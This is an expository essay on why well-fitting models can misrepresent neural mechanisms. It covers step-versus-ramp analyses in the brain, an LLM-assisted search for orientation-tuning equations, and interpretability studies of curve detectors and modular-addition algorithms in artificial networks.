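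Too little data can also make the question unanswerable. *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* reports how often a model comparison correctly identifies simulated steps and ramps. With 40 trials from a neuron firing at 20 spikes per second, the comparison was right 68% of the time under ideal conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. Reaching 80% took about 160 trials, or about 320 when spiking was realistically variable. The mouse recording sessions examined in the paper typically had about 53 usable trials.

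The same ambiguity appears elsewhere in the brain. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classed about half of single trials as ramps and half as steps, but favoured ramps based on other analyses, including one of how the signal's threshold-crossing time relates to movement time.

Recording many neurons at once can avoid the averaging problem, because researchers can then average across neurons within one trial. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that LIP neurons that respond to the same target are scattered through the tissue, so older electrodes rarely recorded many of them together. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* used newer probes and found that the population's activity on single trials behaves like a drifting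 random walk.

This strongly supports the view that the LIP population accumulates evidence, but it does not establish how the individual neurons behave. Latimer and colleagues had already noted that if neurons step at different times within the same trial, their combined activity will ramp. A population of stepping neurons could therefore carry out the computation that the ramping theory describes.

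### Spurious features in models that predict well

An obvious answer to a narrow set of candidates is a flexible model that can take many shapes, with held-out data used to prevent overfitting. Genkin and Engel (2019), in *Beyond generalization*, tested whether this leads to the right interpretation. Their framework describes neural activity with a hidden variable x that moves over a landscape, somewhat like a ball on uneven ground. In simplified notation:

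dx/dt = −D · Φ′(x) + √(2D) · ξ(t)

Φ is the height of the landscape, Φ′ is its slope, ξ is the noise, and D sets the noise's strength. A separate function converts x into a firing rate. A constant slope produces steady drift, as in the ramping model, while valleys hold the activity in place until noise pushes it out, which can look like stepping. An algorithm finds the landscape from the spikes, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between these shapes in advance.

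Genkin and Engel generated artificial spikes from a known landscape and tested whether the algorithm could recover it. During fitting, the algorithm produced many landscapes that predicted the data equally well but did not match the true one. Some had extra hills and valleys caused by noise in the sample. An analyst who picked the model with the best held-out score could easily have reported one of these features as a state of the brain.

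A short calculation shows why a held-out score lets such features through. Suppose an analyst adds a parameter with no real effect, fits it to half the data and tests it on the other half. The held-out log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the test data, changes by approximately:

z₁z₂ − z₁²/2

Here z₁ is the fitted value and z₂ is the value that fitting to the test half would have given, both in units of the standard error. For a useless parameter, they are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average change is −1/2, so useless parameters usually make predictions worse. But the change is positive whenever z₂ has the same sign as z₁ and is more than half as large, which happens 35% of the time. If the test set is a quarter the size of the training set, it happens 42% of the time. Collecting more data makes the spurious effect smaller but doesn't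 change these odds. Requiring a statistically significant improvement, as Hardcastle and colleagues did with entorhinal neurons, excludes useless parameters more reliably than accepting any improvement.

To address this, Genkin and Engel compare the fitted features themselves. They split the data in half and fit the flexible model to each half separately, which gives two series of increasingly complex landscapes. Real hills and valleys should appear in both landscapes of a given complexity, while those produced by noise should differ, so Genkin and Engel keep the most complex pair that still agree. The published version, *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020), also applies the method to recordings from monkeys' visual cortex during a fixation task.

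Requiring the two halves of the data to agree removes features that arise by chance, but not those created by the framework. If the real activity needed two hidden variables, a model with one could produce the same misleading landscape from both halves.

In another kind of held-out test, a model must predict the activity of some neurons from that of others recorded at the same time. Dabholkar and Barak found that models chosen this way often contain extra states, or patterns of activity, that play no part in the real system. In *When predict can also explain* (2024), they propose an additional test in which the model must learn to predict new neurons from only a few trials. Extra states make this harder. For instance, if a model splits one real state into two copies, it must estimate a new neuron's firing rate separately in each, using about half the data.

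### The method applied to premotor cortex

In 2025, Genkin, Chandrasekaran, Engel and their colleagues applied the split-half method to recordings from the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. The recordings came from two monkeys making decisions about easy and hard stimuli, with 75 sessions from one monkey and 66 from the other.

The researchers fitted the landscape together with each neuron's tuning curve for x. Average firing rates do not separate the effects of the two. In one simulation, a neuron had the same tuning curve in two conditions, but x moved more slowly in one of them. In another, x moved the same way in both conditions, but the tuning curve changed. The two simulations produced very similar averages, so an analyst with only the averages could not have told whether the decision was slower or the tuning curve had changed.

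In the monkeys, neurons with very different firing patterns shared one decision variable and differed mainly in how they were tuned to it. The landscape sloped almost steadily towards the correct choice, with a barrier on the way to the wrong one. The researchers interpreted this as an attractor mechanism, like those proposed for grid cells but with only a few stable states. They supported this by applying the same analysis to a simulated network of spiking neurons known to work this way.

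They also used the model to predict the monkeys' choices from neural activity. The predictions were just as accurate when they replaced the fitted landscapes and tuning curves with straight lines, even though this removed the barrier and the varied tuning curves, the main findings about the mechanism. Choice prediction accuracy alone would therefore have given no reason to prefer the attractor.

### When the right answer is known

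Researchers often compare artificial networks with the visual cortex by how well they predict the activity of recorded neurons, and treat the best predictor as the best model of the brain. In 2023, Han, Poggio and Cheung tested this reasoning by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew, then using the standard scores to compare candidate networks with it. The scores did not reliably identify the right network, and they depended considerably on factors unrelated to its design, such as the choice of images. They also gave limited information about broader features of the network's architecture.

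Unrecorded neurons create a different problem, since even the largest recordings cover a small part of a cortical circuit. In 2024, Qian and colleagues simulated circuits, recorded some of their units and trained a second network to reproduce the recordings. The trained network could contain attractors that the original circuit lacked, even though the individual units in both followed the same rules.

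For example, suppose a recorded neuron's activity fades within about 20 milliseconds once its input stops, but an unrecorded neuron sends it a signal that fades over one second. The recorded neuron's activity will then also fade over one second. A model that contains only the recorded neuron can match this by adding self-excitation strong enough to cancel 98% of the decay. The model will predict new recordings of the same kind, even though the real neuron doesn't excite itself. A brief pulse of current would reveal the error, because the real neuron would recover in about 20 milliseconds and the model would take a second.

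Researchers can also compare models' internals. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) studied digital twins, deep networks trained to predict recorded neurons' responses to arbitrary inputs. They trained eight designs on the same recordings from the primary visual cortex of three freely moving mice, then froze each network and tested how much a linear readout could recover from its internal activity.

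Two model designs predicted the neurons' responses almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. A readout could detect a faint target about equally well from both. But it classified a grating's orientation correctly 78% of the time from one and 61% from the other, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Another pair of designs had correlations of 0.458 and 0.461, and orientation accuracies of 41% and 60%.

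Across the eight designs, better predictors still generally supported better readouts, with a correlation of 0.79 for orientation and 0.88 for contrast. The orientation test examined only one stage of each network, so a network with a low score could still have the information at another stage. But the results show that researchers can't infer how a twin represents orientation from how well it predicts neurons.

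Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, found a related mismatch in a leading model of the mouse visual system. They presented drifting gratings and moving dot patterns to the model and grouped its units by how they responded over time. Response patterns change gradually from neuron to neuron in the mouse's primary visual cortex, but units in the model's readout stage, just before the output, fell into separate clusters, each made almost entirely of near-identical units. The final output looked much more like cortex because it mixed many of these units together. An earlier, recurrent stage also resembled cortex more closely than the readout did, but a researcher looking for the brain's mechanism in the readout stage would probably find a product of the model's design.

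### Which limits apply to artificial networks

In Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, Chandrasekaran compares the neuroscientist's problem to watching a car move and guessing what is under the hood. Researchers can look inside an artificial network, and without noise or missing units, they don't need hundreds of repeats to decide whether a unit ramps or steps. Intervening on the network would also expose a false loop like the one in the example above.

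Researchers who study neural networks can recreate some of the neuroscientists' problems through their choice of analysis. Suppose a language model reaches its answer abruptly, but at a different layer for each prompt. If a researcher averages over prompts, the answer will seem to build up gradually from layer to layer, just as averaging over trials with steps at different times produces a ramp in LIP. The jumps would be visible in individual prompts. Similarly, a researcher who studies only one layer or group of units may credit it with computation done elsewhere, even though they could have examined the rest of the network.

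Access to every unit in a network doesn't add to the explanations being compared. If a researcher compares two explanations and both are wrong, one will still score better. Full access also doesn't make prediction a reliable guide to mechanism. Han, Poggio and Cheung had difficulty identifying systems that were artificial networks, so biological noise and missing neurons can't account for the difficulty.

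The split-half check is easier to apply to an artificial network, because researchers can run the network on as many new inputs as they like. But a feature can appear in both of two large samples of similar prompts and still disappear with prompts of another kind.

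## A new equation for orientation tuning, found by automated search

Vision researchers usually model a V1 neuron's response to the angle of a grating as a smooth hump, either a Gaussian or a von Mises curve, exp(κ cos θ), which has much the same shape wrapped round a circle. Both fit single neurons well. But *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, a November 2025 paper from University College London (UCL), reported that these curves give a badly wrong picture of the population as a whole. The researchers used a language model to find a better equation.

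### One angle, many dimensions

The angle of a grating is a single number, so as a grating turns through a full circle, the joint activity of 10,000 neurons traces a closed loop in a 10,000-dimensional space. One number is enough to locate the activity on the loop, but the loop can bend through many perpendicular directions, and researchers count these directions when they call the activity high-dimensional. In a network model by Carandini and Harris, a few hidden variables completely determine the activity, yet it spreads over many directions.

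The number of dimensions is not very informative, because it depends on the experiment. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that in one widely used set of mouse recordings, the number was always in line with the number of stimuli, about 30 for 32 gratings. The rate at which variance falls from one PCA component to the next is more useful. For gratings in mouse V1, the variance of the n-th component falls roughly as n⁻⁴, according to Harris (2025), a summary of the UCL study by one of its researchers. Smooth tuning curves would produce an exponential fall, which soon becomes far steeper. The smooth curves therefore had to be wrong in some way, even though they seemed to fit the individual neurons that make up the population.

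### Equations written as programs

According to The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, the UCL researchers asked the language model to write short Python programs that predict a neuron's response to a stimulus from a few numbers describing the neuron's tuning. A fixed piece of code scored how well each program fitted the recorded neurons. Each new prompt contained the code and scores of earlier programs that had scored well, with plots of where they departed from the measured curves, so the language model could build on them. The search ran for 45 minutes, tried a few hundred equations and cost $8.25.

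The winning equation added a few features to the usual Gaussian. The most important was a free exponent, p:

f(θ) = exp(−|θ/σ|^p)

Here θ is the distance from the neuron's preferred angle and σ sets the width. When p is 2, this is a Gaussian. When p is 1, the two sides meet in a point, and below 1 the point becomes a spike. Between 1 and 2, the top looks round but has infinite curvature at the peak. Most of the V1 neurons had a p of about 1.

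Scientists in other fields call this function the stretched exponential. The two-hump formula that Wu and Van Hooser used has five adjustable numbers, but its exponent is fixed at 2, so an analyst could not have discovered that the exponent was wrong by fitting the formula to data.

### From a pointed peak to a power law

To see how the shape of one curve affects the whole population, suppose that every neuron has the same tuning curve f, shifted to its own preferred angle φ. If f is symmetric, its Fourier series gives:

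f(θ − φ) = a₀ + Σ aₙ (cos nθ · cos nφ + sin nθ · sin nφ)

When the preferred angles are evenly spread, PCA separates these terms. Each frequency n contributes two components, a cosine and a sine, each with variance proportional to aₙ². The population's dimensionality therefore depends on how quickly the squared Fourier coefficients of a single tuning curve shrink as n increases. If the variance follows a power law, the exponent is the same whether we count frequencies or components.

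For the Gaussian exp(−θ²/2σ²), aₙ² is proportional to exp(−n²σ²). For the pointed curve exp(−|θ|/σ), it is proportional to 1/(1 + n²σ²)². With σ at 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, the variances relative to the first frequency are:

| Frequency n | Gaussian curve | Pointed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻³ |

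The two curves hardly differ in the first three frequencies, which contain most of the variance, but by the tenth they differ by a factor of about 100 million.

The same reasoning works for other values of p. Close to its peak, f is approximately 1 − |θ/σ|^p, and at high frequencies the Fourier coefficients depend almost entirely on how this part of the curve departs from smoothness:

aₙ ≈ c · sin(πp/2) / n^(p+1)

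The number c depends on p and σ but not on n. Squaring aₙ gives a power law with exponent 2(p + 1), which is 4 when p is 1. Among exponents p above 0 and up to 2, only the customary choice, p = 2, makes the sine zero and removes the power law, leaving only the Gaussian's exponential fall.

The population's response changes continuously with the angle even when the peak is pointed. Its squared speed along its loop is proportional to Σ n² aₙ². This sum is finite if the variances fall faster than n⁻³, which they do whenever p is above 1/2.

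A linear readout, which adds up the neurons' activity with fixed weights, needs high frequencies to tell similar angles apart. With the Gaussian curve above, it would have to amplify the tenth frequency, and any noise along with it, about 240,000 times more than the first. With the pointed curve, it would have to amplify it about 21 times more. *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a 2026 conference poster from UCL, describes simulations in which a linear readout could discriminate fine differences in angle with the new curves but not with smooth ones, however large its weights.

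### How a good fit hid the error

For single neurons, the new equation was only modestly better than the old one, because it improved the fit only for stimuli near the peak. For example, if a neuron's true tuning curve is exp(−|θ|/σ) with σ at 0.5 radians, a Gaussian with adjustable height, width and baseline already explains about 97% of its variance. If the neuron fires 40 spikes per second at its peak, the fitted Gaussian predicts about 31 there, but more than five degrees from the peak its error is at most about 3 spikes per second.

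A population built from the fitted Gaussian has far too little variance at high frequencies, even though the fit of 97% would satisfy most analysts. The variance at the tenth frequency is about 10⁻⁸ of the variance at the first, when it should be 2 × 10⁻³. The fit can miss this error because explained variance depends mostly on the low frequencies, and the disagreement about dimensionality concerns the high ones. Fitting a cosine to a narrow curve in the motor cortex produces a similar error, but here the fit is much better and the theoretical consequence much larger.

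Typical experiments also make the peak hard to see. With twelve directions 30 degrees apart, only one neuron in three has a stimulus within five degrees of its preferred direction, and the data contain no frequency above six cycles. The poster describes recordings with finely spaced gratings, which are better suited to the question.

Averaging across trials could still create a pointed peak that no single trial contains, much as averaging abrupt steps produces a ramp. This could happen if a neuron's smooth tuning curve varied in width from trial to trial. Averaging equally tall Gaussians whose widths follow one half of a bell curve gives exactly exp(−|θ|/σ).

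### A prediction outside the score

The strongest evidence for the equation is that it predicted the population's power law even though the search had scored only single-neuron fits. The researchers already knew that high-dimensional codes require curves that aren't smooth, but they had not given the language model this information. It added pointed peaks because they slightly improved the score.

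A power law alone would be weak support. Harris joked in Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* (2019) that the number of exclamation marks in Donald Trump's tweets follows one. The UCL result is more specific because the value of p fitted to single neurons predicts the exponent for the population. A p near 1 implies an exponent near 4, and the measured exponent was about 4.

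The population's variances follow from the neurons' average responses, however, so a table listing every neuron's response to every angle would reproduce them too. The equation does so with a few numbers per neuron, which suggests that those numbers capture the part of the shape that matters. As further support, the equation also fitted head direction cells in the thalamus better than all the classical models did.

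The researchers showed that a stabilised supralinear network can turn smooth inputs into pointed outputs. In this network, each unit's output grows faster than its input, while inhibition keeps the total activity in check. This is one possible mechanism for the pointed peaks, but the tuning curves alone can't establish that V1 uses it.

### The re-analysis of natural images

The idea that mouse V1 has a high-dimensional code became prominent with *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). It found that in responses to natural images, the variance of the n-th component fell as 1/n, much more slowly than in responses to gratings. The researchers argued that this was about as slowly as the variance could fall before the code became unstable and similar images produced very different activity.

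In the same month as the UCL study, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) challenged this result. A draft by Pospisil and Pillow (2024) explains the problem. The original method, cross-validated PCA, uses two presentations of each image to separate the signal, meaning the response to the image, from noise. But it chooses its components using both signal and noise, so noise can turn them away from the directions in which the signal varies most. In simulations with a known power law, the method underestimated how steep the fall was.

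Pospisil and Pillow estimated the average of the variances, the average of their squares and so on for higher powers, then looked for a sequence of variances that matched all these averages, rather than estimating components one at a time. A single power law fitted the natural-image recordings poorly. A power law whose exponent changed from about 0.5 for the first ten components to 1.2 for the rest fitted better. Under this description, 357 components contain 75% of the variance, compared with 902 if the variance of the nth component falls as 1/n.

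This also depends on a chosen formula, and the simulations that validated the new method used only data from a true power law. How visual cortex responds to natural images more broadly also remains an open question. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found a power law in human brain scans, and it held on new data across nearly four orders of magnitude, but each measurement in a scan combines the activity of many neurons.

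The re-analysis doesn't undermine the main argument about gratings, because it concerns natural images and its correction is small compared with the difference between a Gaussian and a pointed curve. Changing an exponent from 1.0 to 1.2 can't account for a factor of 100 million at the tenth frequency.

It could weaken the close match between the equation's prediction and the population's variances. If the same method had made the fall for gratings look too slow by the same proportion, the true exponent would be about 4.8 instead of 4. That would imply a p of 1.4, at which the peaks would still not be smooth, but the single-neuron fits cluster near 1.

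### What an automated search can reach

A search over programs can return a formula that nobody on the team had considered, whereas a comparison of existing formulas cannot. The stretched exponential was already known in science, and the UCL researchers later wondered why they hadn't tried it themselves. The language model's advantage was that it could draw on formulas from other fields and test many of them quickly.

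The search also returned an equation short enough to analyse. A deep network might have fitted the same curves, but deriving the exponent 2(p + 1) from it would have been harder. A formula can lead to an explanation even if it doesn't fit perfectly. In *The neural code*, Harris compares such simple formulas to Kepler's ellipses, which helped Newton find the law of gravitation.

People still chose the question, the data and the scoring rule, and these choices determined what the search could find. If they had recorded only widely spaced angles, the same search could easily have kept the Gaussian. People also recognised why the winning equation mattered, and produced the proof and the models of how the code might be useful.

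Trying hundreds of equations on the same neurons also increases the chance that the best-scoring equation did well partly because of noise. A related project, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, guards against this by running the search on half of the subjects and evaluating the resulting programs on the other half. It also runs three separate searches for each dataset, which helps to show whether a result depends on the path a particular search took.

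Even a large set of candidates reflects the instructions given to the language model. Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) used a similar system to search for models of cognition. It found better programs when the prompt described the dataset and suggested a framework based on learning from rewards than when the prompt was uninformative. Such hints improve the search but also steer it towards the kind of explanation researchers already expect. A simple neural network without these constraints predicted the data significantly better than either the classic models or the discovered programs, so the programs had missed some of the predictable structure in the data.

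## Curve detectors and Fourier features in artificial networks since 2020

Researchers who study artificial networks have adopted many of the neuroscientists' formulas and experiments. In vision networks they look for Gabor functions and plot tuning curves, and in networks that do arithmetic they look for sines and cosines. They can also read and change every connection, so they can run stronger tests than Ringach or Georgopoulos could.

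### Curve detectors in a vision network

InceptionV1 is a network trained to sort photographs into categories. Some units in its early layers resemble Gabor functions, and *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* likens others to the complex cells of V1. Some units slightly deeper respond to curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten of these units for *Curve Detectors* (2020).

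Cammarata and colleagues took many of their experiments from visual neuroscience. They rotated photographs and recorded how each unit's activation changed, which gave a bell-shaped tuning curve for every unit. They also drew artificial curves, and the best ones drove units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. One researcher labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how one of the units had responded to them. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of that unit's activity, weighted by how strongly and how often it fires. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that the labeller missed, which is plausible but doesn't rule out that the unit also responds to other things.

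Artificial curves can also mislead, because they show only how a unit responds to curves. One unit in a later layer looked like a detector of upward curves with odd extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

The connections between units provide evidence beyond resemblance. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe the weights that link a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the second unit fires when the first detects pieces of the curve in the right places. Later units combine curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their account of the mechanism. They report that the artificial units responded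 much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

The replacement proves that the proposed mechanism can produce this tuning. But it was less robust to colour and texture than the original circuit, which also has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues don't understand.

Despite the borrowed vocabulary, Olah and colleagues also found units that nobody had gone looking for. These units respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and probably help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. But the search through individual units missed a curve detector that was a direction across many units. The tuning curves of the ten units left gaps at certain orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found the detector in one of these gaps.

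### How a small network adds

Arithmetic allows a more complete test, because the researcher knows the right answer to every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. Sums wrap around to zero at 113, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised these, but began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

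Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's algorithm from its weights and activations. The network first turns each input into waves at a few frequencies:

a → cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

Here k is the number of cycles that the wave completes over the 113 numbers. The network then combines the waves for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

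sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The right answer makes the angle zero or a whole number of turns, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

One frequency would hardly be enough, because for any k some wrong answer is only 1/113 of a cycle away from the right one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. The main network in the study used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves have the same height, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, score 2.6.

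### Which part of the claim could have failed

Like any tuning curve, the network's scores were certain to have a Fourier series, in this case with 56 frequencies. Even the expression cos(w(a + b − c)) proves little on its own. Suppose a network had memorised every answer and gave the right one a score of 1 and all others 0. Its scores would be exactly:

(1/113) · [1 + 2 Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)], with k running from 1 to 56

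This lookup table contains the same terms as the algorithm, but each of the 56 frequencies explains an equal share of the table's variance, so any five explain only 9%. In the trained network, five frequencies explained 95%. The claim that a few frequencies suffice could easily have been false.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network needs those frequencies. They measured its loss, which is high when the network gives little probability to the right answer. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. In another test, they removed the ten directions in the hidden units' activity that carry the five cosines and five sines. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer equal probability. When they instead kept only those ten directions,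 the loss halved.

They also used the formula to study earlier stages of training, measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies. Its performance with those frequencies began to improve thousands of passes before test accuracy suddenly jumped, so the network had been building the algorithm gradually while its answers to new pairs were still poor.

The evidence was less direct for the middle step, where the network combines a and b. A quadratic expression in waves of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 hidden units, and replacing all 433 units with their expressions raised the loss by only 3%. But such expressions can take many shapes, and deleting frequencies from the output doesn't show how the network produced them.

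### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can compute nearly the same output from the same input waves by another method. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much the network draws on each input. Attention can multiply one quantity by another, which the trigonometric identities require. Without attention, networks learned a method that avoids multiplication.

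Both methods place each number on a circle at the angle wa. The method that Nanda and colleagues described adds the two angles, as the hand of a clock does. The other, which Zhong and colleagues call the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The part in square brackets is a direction that depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The factor in front can be negative, which puts some midpoints on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values remove this ambiguity, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and the network's hidden units can easily compute them. The two methods then give these scores:

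clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both networks have circles in the inputs and a few frequencies in the output, so an analyst who looked only for these could not tell the networks apart. The extra factor distinguishes them. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, so it gives no direction. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

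Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish pizzas from clocks. The first, distance irrelevance, is low if the right answer's score depends mainly on the difference between the inputs a and b. It was 0.17 for their example pizza and 0.85 for their example clock. The second, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input. It should be high for a pizza, which works from the sum of the two input vectors. It was 99% for the pizza and 33% for the clock.

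"The Clock and the Pizza" also reduced the pizza network to one circle at a time and fitted both formulas to its output. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. An analyst who had only the clock formula might have accepted it. Even if the output followed the pizza formula exactly, a clock formula with a fitted amplitude would explain (2/π)² / (1/2), or 81%, of the variance. This is because the extra factor in the pizza formula never changes sign, so it alters the size of the waves but not their shape.

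As Zhong and colleagues increased the attention, networks shifted from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But their map of the two methods includes only networks whose inputs form nearly perfect circles. Of the networks that learned the task perfectly, 34% of those with one layer met this condition, as did 6–12% of the deeper ones. The map therefore omits most of the successful networks, much as a plot of Gabor shapes omits more than half of Ringach's receptive fields. Some of the omitted networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. The condition was strict, so it may also have excluded networks with slightly imperfect circles.

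### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) bases its account on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to find a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

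If a network adds modulo 66, a wave with 11 cycles over the 66 numbers repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so a unit that follows it responds to the remainder after division by 6. When the modulus is prime, as 113 and 59 are, no wave with a whole number of cycles repeats before the full range of numbers ends. McCracken and colleagues argue that near-repeats are enough. With 11 cycles over 67 numbers, two numbers that are 6 apart differ in phase by only 1/67 of a cycle, so a unit that responds strongly to one will respond almost as strongly to the other. They call a set of such near-equivalent numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different set, and the network outputs the number that all the sets share.

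This account predicts that if a network's frequencies are random, the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other by a tenth of the maximum score. Doubling the modulus raises the number of frequencies needed by less than one. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, for both prime and composite moduli.

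The logarithmic growth is good evidence because other solutions exist. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors use every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding either learned vectors or depth changes this. Their finding that units respond to approximate cosets is weaker evidence, because once the waves are established, the cosets are another way of describing them. They prove that any first-layer unit with the right kind of wave must respond to an approximate coset, and an approximate coset can contain about half of all numbers.

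Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the clock more directly. They start from the finding that the total input to a first-layer hidden unit is usually a wave in a plus a wave in b:

input = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

This has no product of the two, which the clock needs. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the units' joint activity forms a flat disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. If the phases are unrelated, it forms a torus, the shape that Gardner and colleagues found in grid cells. Neither case can produce the circle that the clock account predicts.

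Researchers downloaded the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and applied PCA to the units for one frequency. Two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The researchers then trained hundreds of networks with adjustable attention and hundreds without it. Networks of both types mostly had matching phases. The two types overlapped on both measurements from 2023, so neither measurement always distinguished them.

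This is strong evidence against a clean division into clocks and pizzas. But the claim that the networks are the same goes too far, because gradient symmetricity still differed considerably between the two types, and some units in the networks with attention did contain the product that the clock requires. A better summary is that attention contributes some multiplication, but the hidden units do most of the computation. The earlier account of the inputs and outputs still holds, and the dispute is about the step between them. The 2023 description remains common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives the algorithm as trigonometric identities.

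### Why small networks find waves

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of where the waves could come from. They study tasks in which a network must combine a sequence of operations, such as several rotations, into one. Modular addition is the simplest case, and multiplying permutations is a harder one. They prove that two-layer networks with starting weights close to zero learn modular addition one frequency at a time. The order depends on how strongly each frequency is present in the code that represents the numbers.

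The usual code gives each number its own input line, and all frequencies are equally strong in it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a network to use 14 cycles rather than 15, which fits the finding that networks with different random starting weights use different frequencies. The theory also implies that training itself separates the task into frequencies in these networks, so the waves are more than the analyst's choice of basis.

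### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, along with everything else, and nobody gives them a circle of 113 numbers. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless found periodic structure in three mid-sized models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described a number's representation as a helix, a line that winds around several circles at once. The position of a number a depends on these nine quantities:

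a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The straight part of the helix represents the number's size, and the circle with period T = 10 represents its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with circles alone, polynomials and principal components by replacing a model's internal representation of a number with each fitted version and measuring how well the model could still add. They concluded that the models add by a version of the clock, using the helices for a and b to produce the helix for a + b.

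Nikankin and colleagues had reached a conclusion in 2024 that sounds different. They studied individual units in models of similar size and found that a small share of them did most of the arithmetic. Each of these units seemed to follow a simple rule, such as responding when a number falls in a certain range or when the result has a certain remainder, and raised the probability of the matching answers. The researchers called this set of rules a "bag of heuristics" and showed that together the rules explained most of the models' accuracy.

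An analyst can describe the same unit as a wave by fitting its input, or as a rule by listing the prompts that make it fire. If a unit receives cos(2π(a + b − 3)/10) as its input and fires only when this exceeds 0.9, it will fire exactly when the sum a + b ends in 3. With the input cos(2π(a + b − 50)/100) and the same threshold, it will fire when the sum is between 43 and 57.

The accounts conflict over how well the units work together. If a model adds angles, rotating its representation of a by the angles that correspond to adding 1 should raise the answer by 1 on almost every prompt. If it uses a loose collection of rules, the same change could produce the correct answer on some prompts and fail on others where a rule is missing. This experiment would reveal more about the mechanism than another comparison of fits.

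The periods are weak evidence that a model uses trigonometry, because decimal notation can also produce them. A model could store ten unrelated vectors, one for each last digit, and look them up. On average, 5/9 of the variance among these vectors is at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the rest is at 10/3 and 5/2. A Fourier analysis would therefore find three of the helix's four periods in the table, even though nobody designed circles into it and training didn't favour them. The theory of Marchetti and colleagues doesn't settle whether the periods come from trigonometry or notation, because it covers small networks trained on a complete mathematical task. If they come from notation, a model trained on numbers written in base 12 should have periods such as 12, 6 and 4 instead of 10 and 5.

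## Three explanations of one network that multiplies permutations

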